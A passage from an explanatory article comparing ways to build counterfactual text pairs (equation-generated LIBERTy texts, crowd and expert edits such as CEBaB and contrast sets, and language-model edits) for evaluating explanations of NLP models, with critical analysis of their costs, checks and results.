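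Suppose a woman's race and age both have the value 1. If the noise for education is 0.35, her education is 0.4 × 2 + 0.35 = 1.15, which rounds to 1 (a bachelor's degree). If the noise for experience is 0.5, her experience is 1.3, which rounds to 1 (6–10 years). If we change her gender to male and keep both noise values fixed, education rises to 1.55, which rounds to 2 (a master's degree), and experience rises to 1.6, which rounds to 2 (11–25 years).

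That calculation follows Pearl's three steps for a counterfactual:

1. *Abduction* establishes the background of the original case. Normally a researcher must infer it, but here the generating program has recorded every noise value.
2. *Action* sets the target concept to its new value.
3. *Prediction* recalculates everything that depends on it and leaves the rest alone.

If the woman's education noise had been 0.2, changing her gender would have moved her education only from 1.0 to 1.4, and both round to 1, so nothing else on the CV would have changed. Adding 0.4 changes the rounded value in roughly two out of five cases, so the direct and total edits are the same in most of the CV dataset's gender pairs.

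GPT-4o then turns the values into a text, without being given the graph. Toker and colleagues run it at zero temperature, so it always chooses the most probable next word instead of drawing words at random. Random draws would add noise that could not be recorded and reused for the second text, and in practice they often gave the second text an entirely new story. But without randomness, the same values always give the same text, and the texts are generic.

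Two more background variables, which are the same for both texts in a pair, solve this. A *persona* supplies personal details, such as a hobby or a family anecdote, and a *template* supplies the structure. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the personas and templates. It derived 1,235 CV templates from 342 personal statements found online, and the medical templates from 1,310 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for diagnoses.

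LIBERTy has three datasets:

| Dataset | Text | Label to predict | Pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 | 311 |
| CVs | Personal statement | Quality of the applicant | 998 | 313 |

Gender has both direct and indirect effects in the violence data. In the equation for violence, being male directly adds 0.5. Men are also more likely to work in higher-risk departments, which adds 0.25, while their licences and seniority subtract about 0.1. The total effect before rounding is therefore about 0.65.

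When one nurse in this dataset, James, is changed to a woman, the equations also change the nurse's specialty from psychiatry to intensive care. GPT-4o made other changes that no equation accounts for. James says he first trained as a registered nurse and then found his calling as a practical nurse, while the woman says she trained as a practical nurse because she wanted to start quickly. In a CV pair, an applicant's socioeconomic status changes from low to medium, and the new version adds that she has led teams, which a hiring model might well reward. Toker and colleagues call the effects measured on such pairs exact because the same background always leads to the same second text, but those effects include any effect of GPT-4o's incidental rewording.

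Thirteen annotators checked a sample and found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts, with 100% for disease and 84.7% for CVs. Toker and colleagues suspect the CV figure is lower because GPT-4o filters socially sensitive details. The annotators also rated how likely it was that the same person could have written both texts in a parallel world where only the listed concepts differ. The average rating was 4.44 out of 5 overall and 4.07 for CVs.

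### Matching did better than model-written edits

Toker and colleagues used the pairs to grade methods that estimate a concept's effect without using the second text in each pair. They studied five models. DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 had been trained on LIBERTy's texts and labels, while Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o were given only instructions.

One method uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to edit the original text and measures how the studied model's output changes. The prompt lists the confounders to keep and the mediators that may need adjusting. Another method, called matching, finds the three most similar existing texts with the new value of the concept and averages the model's outputs on them. Versions of matching differ in how they measure similarity. The most successful one compares the texts' activations in an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, after training the encoder to predict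 the dataset's label.

The estimates are evaluated with two scores. *Error distance* averages three measures of how far an estimate is from the effect seen in the LIBERTy pair, so a perfect estimate scores 0. *Order-faithfulness* measures how often a method correctly orders the effects of two concept changes to the same text, for each possible label. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

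| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, identical predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, encoder without further training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits written by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from activations (disease only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

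The two leading approaches also differed in how well they ranked concepts by their average effect over a whole dataset. Matching with the trained encoder ordered 85% of concept pairs correctly on average, compared with 61% for Gemini's edits.

This reversed an earlier result on CEBaB's restaurant reviews, where Gat and colleagues had found that edits written by a language model did better than matching. Toker and colleagues think the language model did better there because people wrote CEBaB's reference edits. A language model asked to make a small edit works much as a person does, so its edits resemble the reference, especially in short reviews. On this view, a good score on CEBaB shows skill at imitating human editors. LIBERTy's reference texts come from equations and a generator, and Gemini has no access to either. Matching has an advantage on LIBERTy because its candidates come from the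 same generator as the reference.

### Testing the explanation

Gemini's edits had their largest error on the disease texts, 0.67, compared with 0.52 on CVs and 0.47 on violence. Missed consequences of a change can't explain this, because five of the seven symptoms influence nothing else, and the other two, light sensitivity and nasal congestion, affect only the headache.

Toker and colleagues also compared four instructions to Gemini, using the CVs and the three trained models. A plain request to change the concept and keep everything else had the largest error, 0.59, which is unsurprising because it asks for a direct effect and the reference is a total effect. A prompt that lists all the concepts and warns that linked ones may need adjusting had the smallest, 0.54. (The paper's text ranks the prompt used in the main experiments first, but that prompt's reported error, 0.57, puts it third.)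 Matching with the trained encoder had an average error of 0.28 on the same texts and models, so asking for the right kind of effect helps but makes up only a small part of the difference between prompting and matching.

Some of matching's lead has a different source. The encoder used for matching is a DeBERTa network trained on the label, and one of the five models under study is also a DeBERTa network trained on the label. The two probably find the same texts similar. The errors for that model and for GPT-4o are far apart:

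| Model studied | Method | Violence | Disease | CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Matching, trained encoder | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| DeBERTa | Edits written by Gemini | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | Matching, trained encoder | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | Edits written by Gemini | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.43 |

Without DeBERTa, matching still has the lower average error over the other four models, about 0.39 compared with 0.56 for Gemini's edits. But for GPT-4o on CVs, Gemini's edits have the smaller error. They also rank the concepts better over the whole CV dataset, 0.75 to 0.64, although matching is slightly better at ordering the effects on individual texts. The consequences of a change spread furthest through the graph in CVs, so Gemini's edits would be unlikely to do well there if human-style editing were the main problem.

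This explanation is still partly plausible. Edits that resemble the reference will score well even if the reference is wrong, which is a fair concern about CEBaB. But the two benchmarks differ in more than who wrote the reference. LIBERTy's texts run to more than 300 words, so a concept may come up in several places and an editor has more chances to miss one. GPT-4o also wrote both texts of each pair in full, whereas Gemini's edits add its own wording to a text it didn't write. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to have people edit LIBERTy's texts, then grade the same methods against both those edits and the existing references.

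### How strongly the models respond to gender and race

Toker and colleagues also used the pairs to measure how sensitive each model is to each concept, by adding up the absolute changes in its output. They report that Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o are less sensitive to demographic concepts than the trained models, and suggest that developers may have reduced this sensitivity in later stages of training.

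That is hard to conclude because direct and total effects differ. On CVs, GPT-4o's sensitivity to gender is 0.21, while the effect of gender on the label in the equations is 0.37. But its sensitivity to education is also about half the corresponding effect, 0.68 compared with 1.36. Since gender influences the label only through education, a model that responds weakly to education will respond weakly to gender in these pairs, however it treats gendered words. On the violence data, GPT-4o's sensitivity to race is 0.72, higher than the 0.48 effect in the equations. Race influences the department there, and GPT-4o responds strongly to the department. Llama-3.1's sensitivity to all seven concepts in that dataset, including seniority and department, is low, between 0.21 and 0.23.

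The claim of reduced sensitivity to gendered or racial words is about direct effects. Testing it would take pairs that change those words but keep the education and department the same.

### Synthetic text and a chosen graph

GPT-4o wrote the texts in LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues defend this choice by noting that annotators found the texts realistic and rated their fluency 4.85 out of 5, and that language models produce a growing share of the text that other models read. But the prompt requires GPT-4o to mention every concept explicitly, which leads to sentences such as "My medium socioeconomic background has instilled in me a strong work ethic". Real applicants reveal their background through schools, addresses and jobs. A method that handles explicit statements well may do worse when the evidence is indirect.

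The other objection is that the designers chose the graph. Toker and colleagues agree that their equations simplify reality, though they based the graphs on earlier research, including a study of violence against nurses in Minnesota. They argue in their appendix that the simplification doesn't matter for the benchmark's purpose. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the studied model does, and the model's behaviour on a pair of texts is a fact even if the graph behind the texts is wrong. This is a reasonable defence for comparing explanation methods, and it helps that the same version of matching had the smallest average error in all three datasets despite their different graphs.

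The defence doesn't extend to the sizes of the effects. The CV equations code race as 0 for Black, 1 for Hispanic, 2 for White and 3 for Asian. Changing an applicant from Black to Asian therefore adds 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 levels of education before rounding, so the second CV usually has a higher degree. In the violence data, each step up the same scale directly lowers the risk by 0.2, but the path through the department raises it by 0.2. Licences and seniority lower it by another 0.1, which makes the total about −0.1. A designer who saw no reason for race to influence a nurse's department would delete that arrow, and the total effect would triple to about −0.3. The texts would differ too, so the same model could show a different "effect of race" when reading them.

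## Edits written by people

For most edited pairs, a person reads a text, follows a short instruction and decides which words to change, without using equations. How well this works depends on what the instruction asks for, how long the text is and what is checked afterwards.

### Reversing the verdict on a film

Kaushik and colleagues hired their editors through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. They admitted only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%, and ran pilots to set the pay and improve the instructions. They started with 50,000 IMDb film reviews, left out the longest fifth to keep the work manageable, and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half favourable and half unfavourable.

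Two workers revised each review under three instructions:

1. The opposite verdict must now be correct.
2. The text must stay coherent.
3. Nothing may change unnecessarily.

The last two can conflict. If a review praises the plot, the acting and the ending, reversing only the remark about the plot leaves a muddled text, but reversing all three may change more than is needed to reverse the verdict. Each worker had to decide which changes were necessary.

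Over four weeks, the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2% because the verdict hadn't changed or the text was spam. They approved neither revision for 60 reviews, and picked an approved revision at random for each of the other 2,440. The low rejection rate shows that people can reliably reverse a verdict, but not how often they changed something else, because the researchers didn't reject revisions for off-target changes.

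In the pilots, a revision took about five minutes. Workers received $0.65 for each, or about $7.80 an hour, a little above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

### Changing how two sentences relate

The same study included 2,500 sentence pairs from a dataset for natural language inference. In this task, a system decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Workers revised one sentence and kept the other so that a different label became correct. They did this for both of the other labels, so each pair needed four revisions, two of the premise and two of the hypothesis.

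One premise describes an older man with glasses. The hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts it. One editor changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses", which the premise implies. Another changed it to "The man wears bifocals", which may or may not be true.

Three other workers checked each revised pair, at $0.15 per check, and the researchers resolved any disagreements. They kept an original only if all four of its revisions were valid. This removed about 9% of the data and left 9,064 revised pairs.

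These edits are less useful for defining a concept than the edits to film reviews. To contradict the hypothesis "He is fishing", an editor wrote that a man on a river bank had "only a camera". To imply that a cyclist was tall, an editor wrote that she was in a competition for people above seven feet. Each editor changed whichever fact was convenient, so the revisions share a logical relation between two texts but no property that can be found in one text alone.

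The study cost $10,778, an average of about $0.94 per revised text, not counting the weeks the researchers spent reading. Of the 713 workers who took part, 518 wrote edits that were included in the final data.

### What the edits look like

Kaushik and colleagues identified eight common patterns in the revised film reviews, including these six:

| Pattern | Original | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Recasting a fact as a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
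| Suggesting sarcasm | "a deep and realistic view" | "a 'deep' and 'realistic' (who are they kidding?) view" |
| Inserting a modifier | "Atlantis' landscape" | "Atlantis' predictable landscape" |
| Inserting a phrase | "hardly any action" | "hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" |
| Weakening with a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
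| Changing the rating | "one of the worst ever scenes", 3 stars out of 10 | "one of the wildest ever scenes", 8 stars out of 10 |

A list of word swaps would not produce most of these edits. People also noticed that a review's numerical rating has to match its verdict, whereas GPT-4o edited one review to praise the film but left the reviewer's score at 2.

Some of the patterns also introduce other changes. The sarcastic version adds quotation marks and a remark in brackets, and the inserted phrase makes the review longer. If editors often use quotation marks to express contempt, a network can learn to associate the marks with bad reviews.

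Editors also tend to use the same few words. When they made a review favourable, the words they added most often included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing", and the words they removed included "bad", "worst" and "waste". *CORE* (2022), which introduces an automatic editing system, measures how strongly each word is tied to one verdict across originals and revisions. Its z-scores give the distance from chance in standard deviations. "Great" scores 19.4 and "bad" 16.9 with human revisions, compared with 11.2 and 10.5 with the automatic system's revisions. Neither word is a spurious feature, because both express a verdict, but a concept vector built from the human pairs may represent a few common adjectives better than it represents disappointment expressed in other ways. *CORE* also describes a possible remedy, in which graduate students edited sentence pairs while looking at retrieved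 examples, with a reminder to be creative.

### How far two editors agree

Two workers revised each review, so Kaushik and colleagues could compare the two sets of edits. They marked every position in the original where a worker had replaced or inserted something, then divided the number of positions both workers changed by the number at least one changed. This ratio is the Jaccard similarity. If one worker changes words 3, 8 and 15 and the other changes words 8, 15 and 20, they share two of four positions, so the similarity is 50%.

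| Length of review (words and punctuation marks) | Overlap between editors |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 41.6% |
| 51–100 | 32.7% |
| 101–150 | 26.3% |
| 151–200 | 23.4% |
| 201–250 | 21.6% |
| 251–300 | 20.3% |
| 301–329 | 16.2% |
| All lengths | 25.5% |

Editors who agree about sentiment can still have a low overlap, since one may have edited the opening paragraph and the other the last. The measure also ignores word choice, so if one editor replaces "great" with "bad" and the other replaces it with "dull", that counts as full agreement.

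Two people who each changed a random 20% of the positions would overlap by about 11% by chance, and at 30% they would overlap by about 18%. The 16.2% overlap for the longest reviews is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much each editor changed. The numbers do show that people can reverse the sentiment of a long review with many different edits, much as they can make an answer "more helpful" in many ways. The final dataset has only one revision of each review, so its users can't see this variation.

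### Restaurant reviews, one aspect at a time

A verdict on a film combines opinions about the acting, the plot and much else, so reversing it can change all of them. For CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues instead asked editors to change the opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) in a real review from the booking site OpenTable. They told each editor whether to make that opinion positive or negative or to hide it, and asked for the review that would have resulted if everything else about the visit had been the same.

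The 2,299 original reviews covered 1,084 restaurants. The 12,790 edits, between five and six per review on average, brought the dataset to 15,089 texts. All 254 workers had done good work on the researchers' earlier projects, and many took part in more than one phase.

| Phase | Workers | Task | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 183 | Revise a review to meet one goal | $0.25 per edit |
| Validation | 174 | Mark an aspect as positive, negative or impossible to tell | $0.35 per batch of 10 |
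| Rating | 155 | Give the whole text one to five stars | $0.35 per batch of 10 |

Five workers validated each text and five rated it. These ten judgments cost at least $0.35 per text, more than the $0.25 for writing it. In 642 cases a worker happened to validate their own edit, but leaving out those workers' labels would have changed the majority label in only 24 of them.

A majority label required agreement from at least three of the five workers. For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the editor's goal, and 88% of the texts had a majority star rating. The three-vote threshold is lenient. One editor removed all mention of food from a review, leaving "Every request was honored and very friendly staff". Three workers said the text expressed no opinion of the food and two said it praised the food, so the edit counted as a success.

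The instruction also keeps the opinion of the waiter fixed when the food gets worse, although a diner who had a bad meal might have judged the waiter more harshly. A clean CEBaB pair therefore shows the direct effect of one aspect with the others held fixed, but not the total effect of a bad meal. Toker and colleagues deny that comparisons with human-written edits assess causal effects at all, which seems too strong given that direct effect.

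### What nobody checked in CEBaB

Abraham and colleagues count two texts as an edited pair if they come from the same original and their labels differ on only one aspect. This definition requires only the labels for the other three aspects to stay the same, so the cuisine, price, tone, spelling and length could all change. The dataset also lacks some aspect labels. It has food labels for 14,065 texts but noise labels for only 9,541, which leaves more than a third of all its texts without a noise label.

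The paper prints a random sample of pairs. One of the cleanest changes "The food was average, but the service was terrible" by making the food "above average", and the rating rises from two stars to three. Others are less clean:

- "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant" becomes "an extremely loud restaurant". The edit adds noise but also deletes the remark about the hotel, and the rating falls from three stars to one.
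- In two versions of a review of a jazz brunch, meant to differ in service, the ambiance is "quiet" in one and "quite" in the other.
- "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" form a pair for ambiance. The first counts as negative about ambiance and the second as expressing no opinion of it. The rating rises from one star to five.

The last pair passed every check, even though the edit reverses the diner's whole opinion. Anyone who assumed that only the ambiance had changed would conclude that removing a complaint about ambiance raises the rating by four stars.

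The size of an edit wouldn't have revealed the problem. Abraham and colleagues measured the edit distance between originals and edits, which is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. The distances peaked near 0.28 and 0.77, so many edits changed most of a review. But the two Shorebreak sentences are only about 0.08 apart, while cutting "and loved the meal. Found the chicken great!" from a short review gives a distance of about 0.6 and removes only the opinion of the food.

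### Effects on the star rating

Because human readers rated both texts in each pair, Abraham and colleagues could calculate how much changing one aspect changes the star rating. The table shows the average change, with the number of edited pairs in brackets. "Hidden" means the text no longer expresses an opinion about the aspect.

| Aspect | Negative to positive | Negative to hidden | Positive to hidden |
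|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 (898) | +1.37 (1,316) | −1.02 (1,291) |
| Service | +0.98 (851) | +0.91 (857) | −0.53 (938) |
| Ambiance | +0.93 (947) | +0.91 (585) | −0.50 (472) |
| Noise | +0.72 (1,145) | +0.48 (208) | −0.47 (260) |

In the toy lobster review, food mattered twice as much as ambiance when opinions were reversed, but the two mattered equally when opinions were removed. In the real data, food matters about twice as much as ambiance by both measures, at least when the removed opinion was positive. Complaints also affect the rating more than praise does. Removing a complaint about the service raises the rating by 0.91, while removing praise of it lowers the rating by 0.53.

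The columns are not strictly comparable, because their averages must come from different sets of reviews. If the same reviews supplied all three kinds of pair, the change from negative to hidden plus the change from hidden to positive would equal the direct change from negative to positive. For food, the two steps add up to 1.37 + 1.02 = 2.39 stars, but the direct change is 1.84. The other aspects have gaps in the same direction. Some of the difference between columns therefore reflects which reviews went into each.

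The pairs are also spread unevenly. Noise has 1,145 pairs that reverse an opinion but only 208 that hide a negative one, compared with 1,316 such pairs for food. If individual changes vary equally for both aspects, the standard error of the average change from hiding a complaint is about two and a half times as large for noise as for food. Even the large groups are too small for some comparisons. If individual changes have a standard deviation of one star, the gap of 0.05 between service and ambiance in the first column is about as large as its own standard error, so it is not evidence that service matters more.

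For 176 edits, a second worker edited the same original towards the same goal. The two versions usually differed by at most one star in their majority rating, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that the editing procedure adds some noise without a major impact. This is reasonable for averages over hundreds of pairs but less reassuring for a single pair, because one star is more than the average effect of reversing the service, the ambiance or the noise. The workers' personal styles seem to be a smaller problem. A classifier choosing among the ten most prolific workers identified the writer of a text correctly 14% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

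The researchers also trained BERT, a language model, to predict the star rating and ran it on the pairs. Changing an aspect from negative to positive raised its prediction by an average of 1.90 stars for food, 1.42 for service, 1.27 for ambiance and 0.75 for noise. They describe this as well aligned with the human ratings, and the order is the same, but the effect of service is 45% larger on BERT than on readers. To judge methods for explaining a network, CEBaB compares each method's estimate with the change in the network's output on each individual pair, rather than using these averages.

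### Experts instead of crowd workers

Gardner and colleagues argue that a dataset's own authors should edit its test examples. The authors know which abilities they meant to test, and those abilities are hard to explain to a crowd worker in a short instruction. Gardner and colleagues also advise editors not to look at a model's output while they work, because looking would make the edits reflect that model's weaknesses.

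Gardner et al. (2020) define a contrast set around an original text x as any sample of texts within some small distance ε of x, usually with a different correct label. They leave the choice of distance measure to the editor's judgment. A set may contain several edits. A model's *contrast consistency* is the percentage of sets in which it gets every text right, including the original.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets. One dataset tests whether a system can put events in order. An edit there changes "once" to "before" in a sentence saying that an astronaut followed a normal career "once she was picked" by NASA. In a parsing dataset, an edit changes "demanded talks with local US commanders" to "demanded talks with great urgency", so the "with" phrase describes the demanding instead of the talks. A parser got both versions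 right in only 17.3% of the parsing sets.

Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. The parsing edits took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allowed the change and the editor had to redo part of the grammatical analysis.

One of the ten datasets permits a comparison with crowd workers, because three experts edited 588 of the film reviews that Kaushik's workers had edited. Writing and checking took them about 70 hours, or seven minutes per review, so expertise didn't make the work faster. The designs compare as follows:

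| | Kaushik's film reviews | CEBaB | Contrast sets for film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | Crowd workers | Prequalified crowd workers | Three experts |
| Target attribute | Overall verdict | One of four aspects | Overall verdict |
| Originals | 2,440 | 2,299 | 588 |
| Edits | 2,440 | 12,790 | 588 |
| Check on the target | Researchers read each revision | Five workers label each text | Experts validate, and others label a sample |
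| Check on the rest | None beyond the instruction | Labels for the other aspects | None beyond the instruction |

Gardner and colleagues tested whether the edits had made the texts harder for people. Researchers who hadn't written the edits read at least 100 original film reviews and their edited versions, and correctly judged whether the review was positive or negative for 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the edits. Among the four datasets tested, people's accuracy fell most on questions about who or what a passage refers to, from 95.2% to 88.4%. A BERT classifier's accuracy on the film reviews fell more than people's did, from 93.8% to 84.2%, so unclear editing can't explain most of its errors.

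Even experts made off-target changes. One reviewer called a set of short films "rich", and the edited, unfavourable version calls it "low budgeted", which adds a claim about money. A reader who checks only whether the verdict changed will approve this edit, but it will also affect a network that responds to budgets.

### Where human editing is practical

People edit best when readers can recognize the concept and the text states it openly, such as an opinion of the food. Socially loaded concepts are harder. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) reuses a collection in which trained crowd workers made sexist messages non-sexist with minimal changes. Its training data has 1,244 sexist originals but only 648 human edits, partly because the collection's creators had removed invalid ones. Nobody edited in the other direction, which would have meant paying people to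 write sexist messages, so these pairs can show the effect of removing sexism from a text but not of adding it. In a second collection, expert annotators edited texts both to remove hate speech and to add it, and every original has an edit.

The word "minimal" also doesn't specify how to make the edit. An editor can make a sexist message non-sexist by changing the gendered words or by inserting a negation, and *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) treats these as different types of edit.

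Short texts suit human editors better than long ones because two people editing a short review make more similar changes, and a checker can compare both versions in full. For whole documents, researchers have started to have a language model write the edits and people judge them. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a model took about two minutes to insert a flaw into a research paper's reasoning. Annotators examined 92 edits to ten papers and found that 90.2% damaged the paper's soundness as intended, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% were minimal. But their agreement with each other on whether an edit damaged soundness was only 0.20, on a scale where 1 is full agreement, so long technical texts are hard to judge as well as to edit.

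A thousand revisions with three checks each cost $1,100 in wages at Kaushik's rates, and a thousand edits with ten judgments each cost about $600 at CEBaB's. A research group can afford that, and a thousand clean pairs are enough to measure any effect of half a star or more. Larger training sets are harder to produce this way. At five minutes each, 100,000 revised film reviews would take one person about four years of full-time work.

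Recent human-edited datasets are small, and researchers mostly use them for testing. For *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), in-house annotators wrote English counterfactuals for a topic classification dataset, and a language model translated them into the study's other languages. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian benchmark of grammatical minimal pairs, has about ten handwritten pairs per construction. Its Dutch counterpart, BLiMP-NL, has ten handwritten pairs per type, plus 90 per type that were generated semi-automatically and then checked by hand.

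Checking the pairs then takes the most work. Native speakers don't always share the contrast that a pair's writer intended, so one Quebec French benchmark collected 12 judgments on each of its 1,693 pairs. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) uses those judgments to test whether language models could replace the speakers. The risk is that the judges would be the same kind of system as the models being tested, and the paper finds that validating pairs this way does make the benchmark easier for language models.

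## Edits written by language models

A crowd worker needs about five minutes to reverse the sentiment of a film review. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT took two and a half seconds to edit a short restaurant review, or about 40 minutes for a thousand. Time and money therefore hardly limit how many pairs a model can write. The pairs' usefulness depends on whether the edits change only the intended concept.

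### From word lists to prompts

The simplest method swaps words by rule. For sentiment, Wang and Culotta built a program that looks for the words responsible for a verdict and replaces them with antonyms. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this failed. The writer of an unfavourable review found it "amazing" that the makers of a film dared to call it *Wuthering Heights*. The program changed "amazing" to "unimpressive", but the review stayed unfavourable because "amazing" had expressed scorn.

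Infilling methods blank out the important words and have a language model fill the gaps. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, do this in four steps:

1. They train a classifier on the original data and measure how strongly its output responds to small changes in each word's numerical representation. The words with the largest response become the gaps.
2. They train T5, a language model designed for filling gaps, to restore the missing words when it sees the rest of the text and the correct label. A penalty discourages it from restoring the same words when it sees a wrong label, since it might otherwise ignore the label.
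3. They give T5 the text with gaps and a different label.
4. They keep the result only if the classifier assigns it the new label.

For example, the premise "A group of men riding bicycles in a line" implies the original hypothesis, "The men riding together". When the label changed to contradiction, T5 wrote "The men riding horses".

Every word outside the gaps stays the same, which prompting alone cannot guarantee. But the gaps may be poorly chosen, because the classifier used to choose them learned from correlational labels and may respond most to a spurious feature. Wen and colleagues use only texts that the classifier labels correctly, but it can still rely on a spurious feature to do so. They also compared the chosen words with those that people had marked as decisive, and found an agreement of 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match.

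Polyjuice, an earlier infilling system, is a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on existing pairs of originals and revisions from several datasets, with codes for edit types such as negation, insertion and deletion. A user can ask for a negation but not for a particular label, so people still have to label the results, as Wen and colleagues point out.

Howard and colleagues allow much larger edits. Their program looks up the words of a review in ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, and lists those that carry content, such as "film" or "source material". A version of GPT-2 trained only on text with the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence. The program searches for the sentence y that maximizes

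p(y | x) − λ Σ (1 − Cⱼ)

Here x is the opening words that the new sentence borrows from the original, and p is the probability that this version of GPT-2 assigns to the sentence. Cⱼ is 1 if the sentence contains the listed concept j and 0 if it doesn't. The large constant λ heavily penalizes every missing concept.

The program checks whether the required words appear, but not whether they keep their meanings. In the *Wuthering Heights* review, the required words included "guts" and "heights". One new version begins "But the film guts its source material" and later mentions "heights of artistry", so "guts" no longer refers to the makers' nerve and "heights" is no longer part of the book's title.

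Instruction-following language models have made most of this machinery unnecessary. Gat and colleagues give the model a review, name the aspect to change and its new value, and list the aspects to keep. They use a causal diagram to decide what to list. The list always includes confounders, but it includes mediators only if the researcher wants to measure the direct effect.

They tried both kinds of prompt on GPT-4 with a message from a patient who has a bad cough, a sore throat and a dulled sense of taste. A bad cough can cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a mediator. One prompt asked for a weaker cough and told GPT-4 to keep the other two symptoms fixed. In two attempts, GPT-4 rewrote the sentences about the cough and copied everything else word for word.

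The other prompt kept only the loss of taste fixed and mentioned that a cough could affect the throat. One attempt reduced the sore throat to "a slight soreness". The other merely added that swallowing was painful "though not severely so", but it also reworded the sentence about taste, replacing "Another strange thing" with "What's more peculiar". These four outputs are only an illustration, but they suggest a drawback of asking for total effects, which is that a model allowed to change a second symptom may also rephrase a third. The prompt also doesn't specify how often a milder cough should come with a less sore throat, and Gat and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may get this frequency wrong.

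Some newer systems check each edit and ask for another if it fails. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues reject an edit if more than one or two other concepts change, then tell the model why and allow up to five new attempts. They drop the edit if all of these fail, so the remaining pairs probably overrepresent texts that are easy to edit. The check also covers only the concepts on their list. In their example, "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" becomes "I feel a strong headache since this morning". The edit removes the sensitivity to light but also adds when the headache started.

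### Four measures and how they conflict

Most studies score machine edits with some of these measures:

- The *flip rate* is the share of edits that change a classifier's prediction. It stands in for whether the target attribute changed.
- *Similarity* shows how much of the text survived. Researchers either count the changed words or characters, or have an encoder turn both texts into vectors and compute the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical texts.
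- *Perplexity* is a measure of fluency, and lower is better. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it equals exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ)), where p(tᵢ) is the probability that a language model gives to token i after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.
- *Diversity* is the average distance between several edits of the same original.

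An edit can do well on one of these and badly on another. Howard and colleagues give several edits of a 25-word comment on a video game. The writer regrets having "had to rent a Dreamcast to play it" but, even after finishing the game, adds "I can't wait to buy it for PS2", a rival console. The table shows how many words each edit inserts, deletes or replaces.

| Method | What the edit does | Word changes | Verdict on the game |
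|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym swap | "Unfortunately" becomes "Fortunately" | 1 | Still positive |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, keeping a long opening | The ending becomes "can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox" | 5 | Negative |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, keeping one word | "Unfortunately it's not nearly as good as the dreamcast ps2 version" | 24 | Negative |

The antonym swap changes the least and reads well, but it does not reverse the verdict. The shortest text reverses the verdict but leaves out the rental, the finished game and the planned purchase, and it refers to a "dreamcast ps2 version" that could not exist. The five-word edit is the best of the three, although it mentions the Xbox, which the original does not.

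A person could reverse the verdict with two changes, by writing "I don't want to buy it for PS2". But "even though I did beat it" would then make little sense, because having finished a game is a reason not to buy it again. Fixing that phrase would take more changes, so the smallest edit isn't the most coherent one.

Small edits also tend to reuse the same few words, which Wen and colleagues warn can create new spurious features. Howard and colleagues accept larger edits partly for this reason.

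None of these measures specifically detects off-target changes. The added Xbox barely affects similarity or perplexity and has no effect on the flip rate, so finding and removing such changes requires other methods.

### ChatGPT and the restaurant reviews

Gat and colleagues tested machine edits against the human edits in CEBaB. For each machine edit, they compared the change it caused in a rating model's output with the change the human edit caused, using the same kind of error distance as in LIBERTy.

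Gat and colleagues tested 24 changes, six for each of the four aspects, on five rating models. Three of the models were small networks trained on CEBaB reviews, and two were versions of Llama 2 that received only instructions. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and a small T5 model trained on CEBaB's human edits generated the edits. Gat and colleagues also tried matching.

| Source of the second text | Error with one text | Error averaging ten texts |
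|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT with instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching, encoder trained partly on ChatGPT's edits | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching, identical predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Machine edits did much better than matching on these short reviews, the opposite of the later result on LIBERTy. One reason is that matching had only about 730 real reviews to choose from. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to this pool, the best matching method usually selected them, and its error fell to 0.09.

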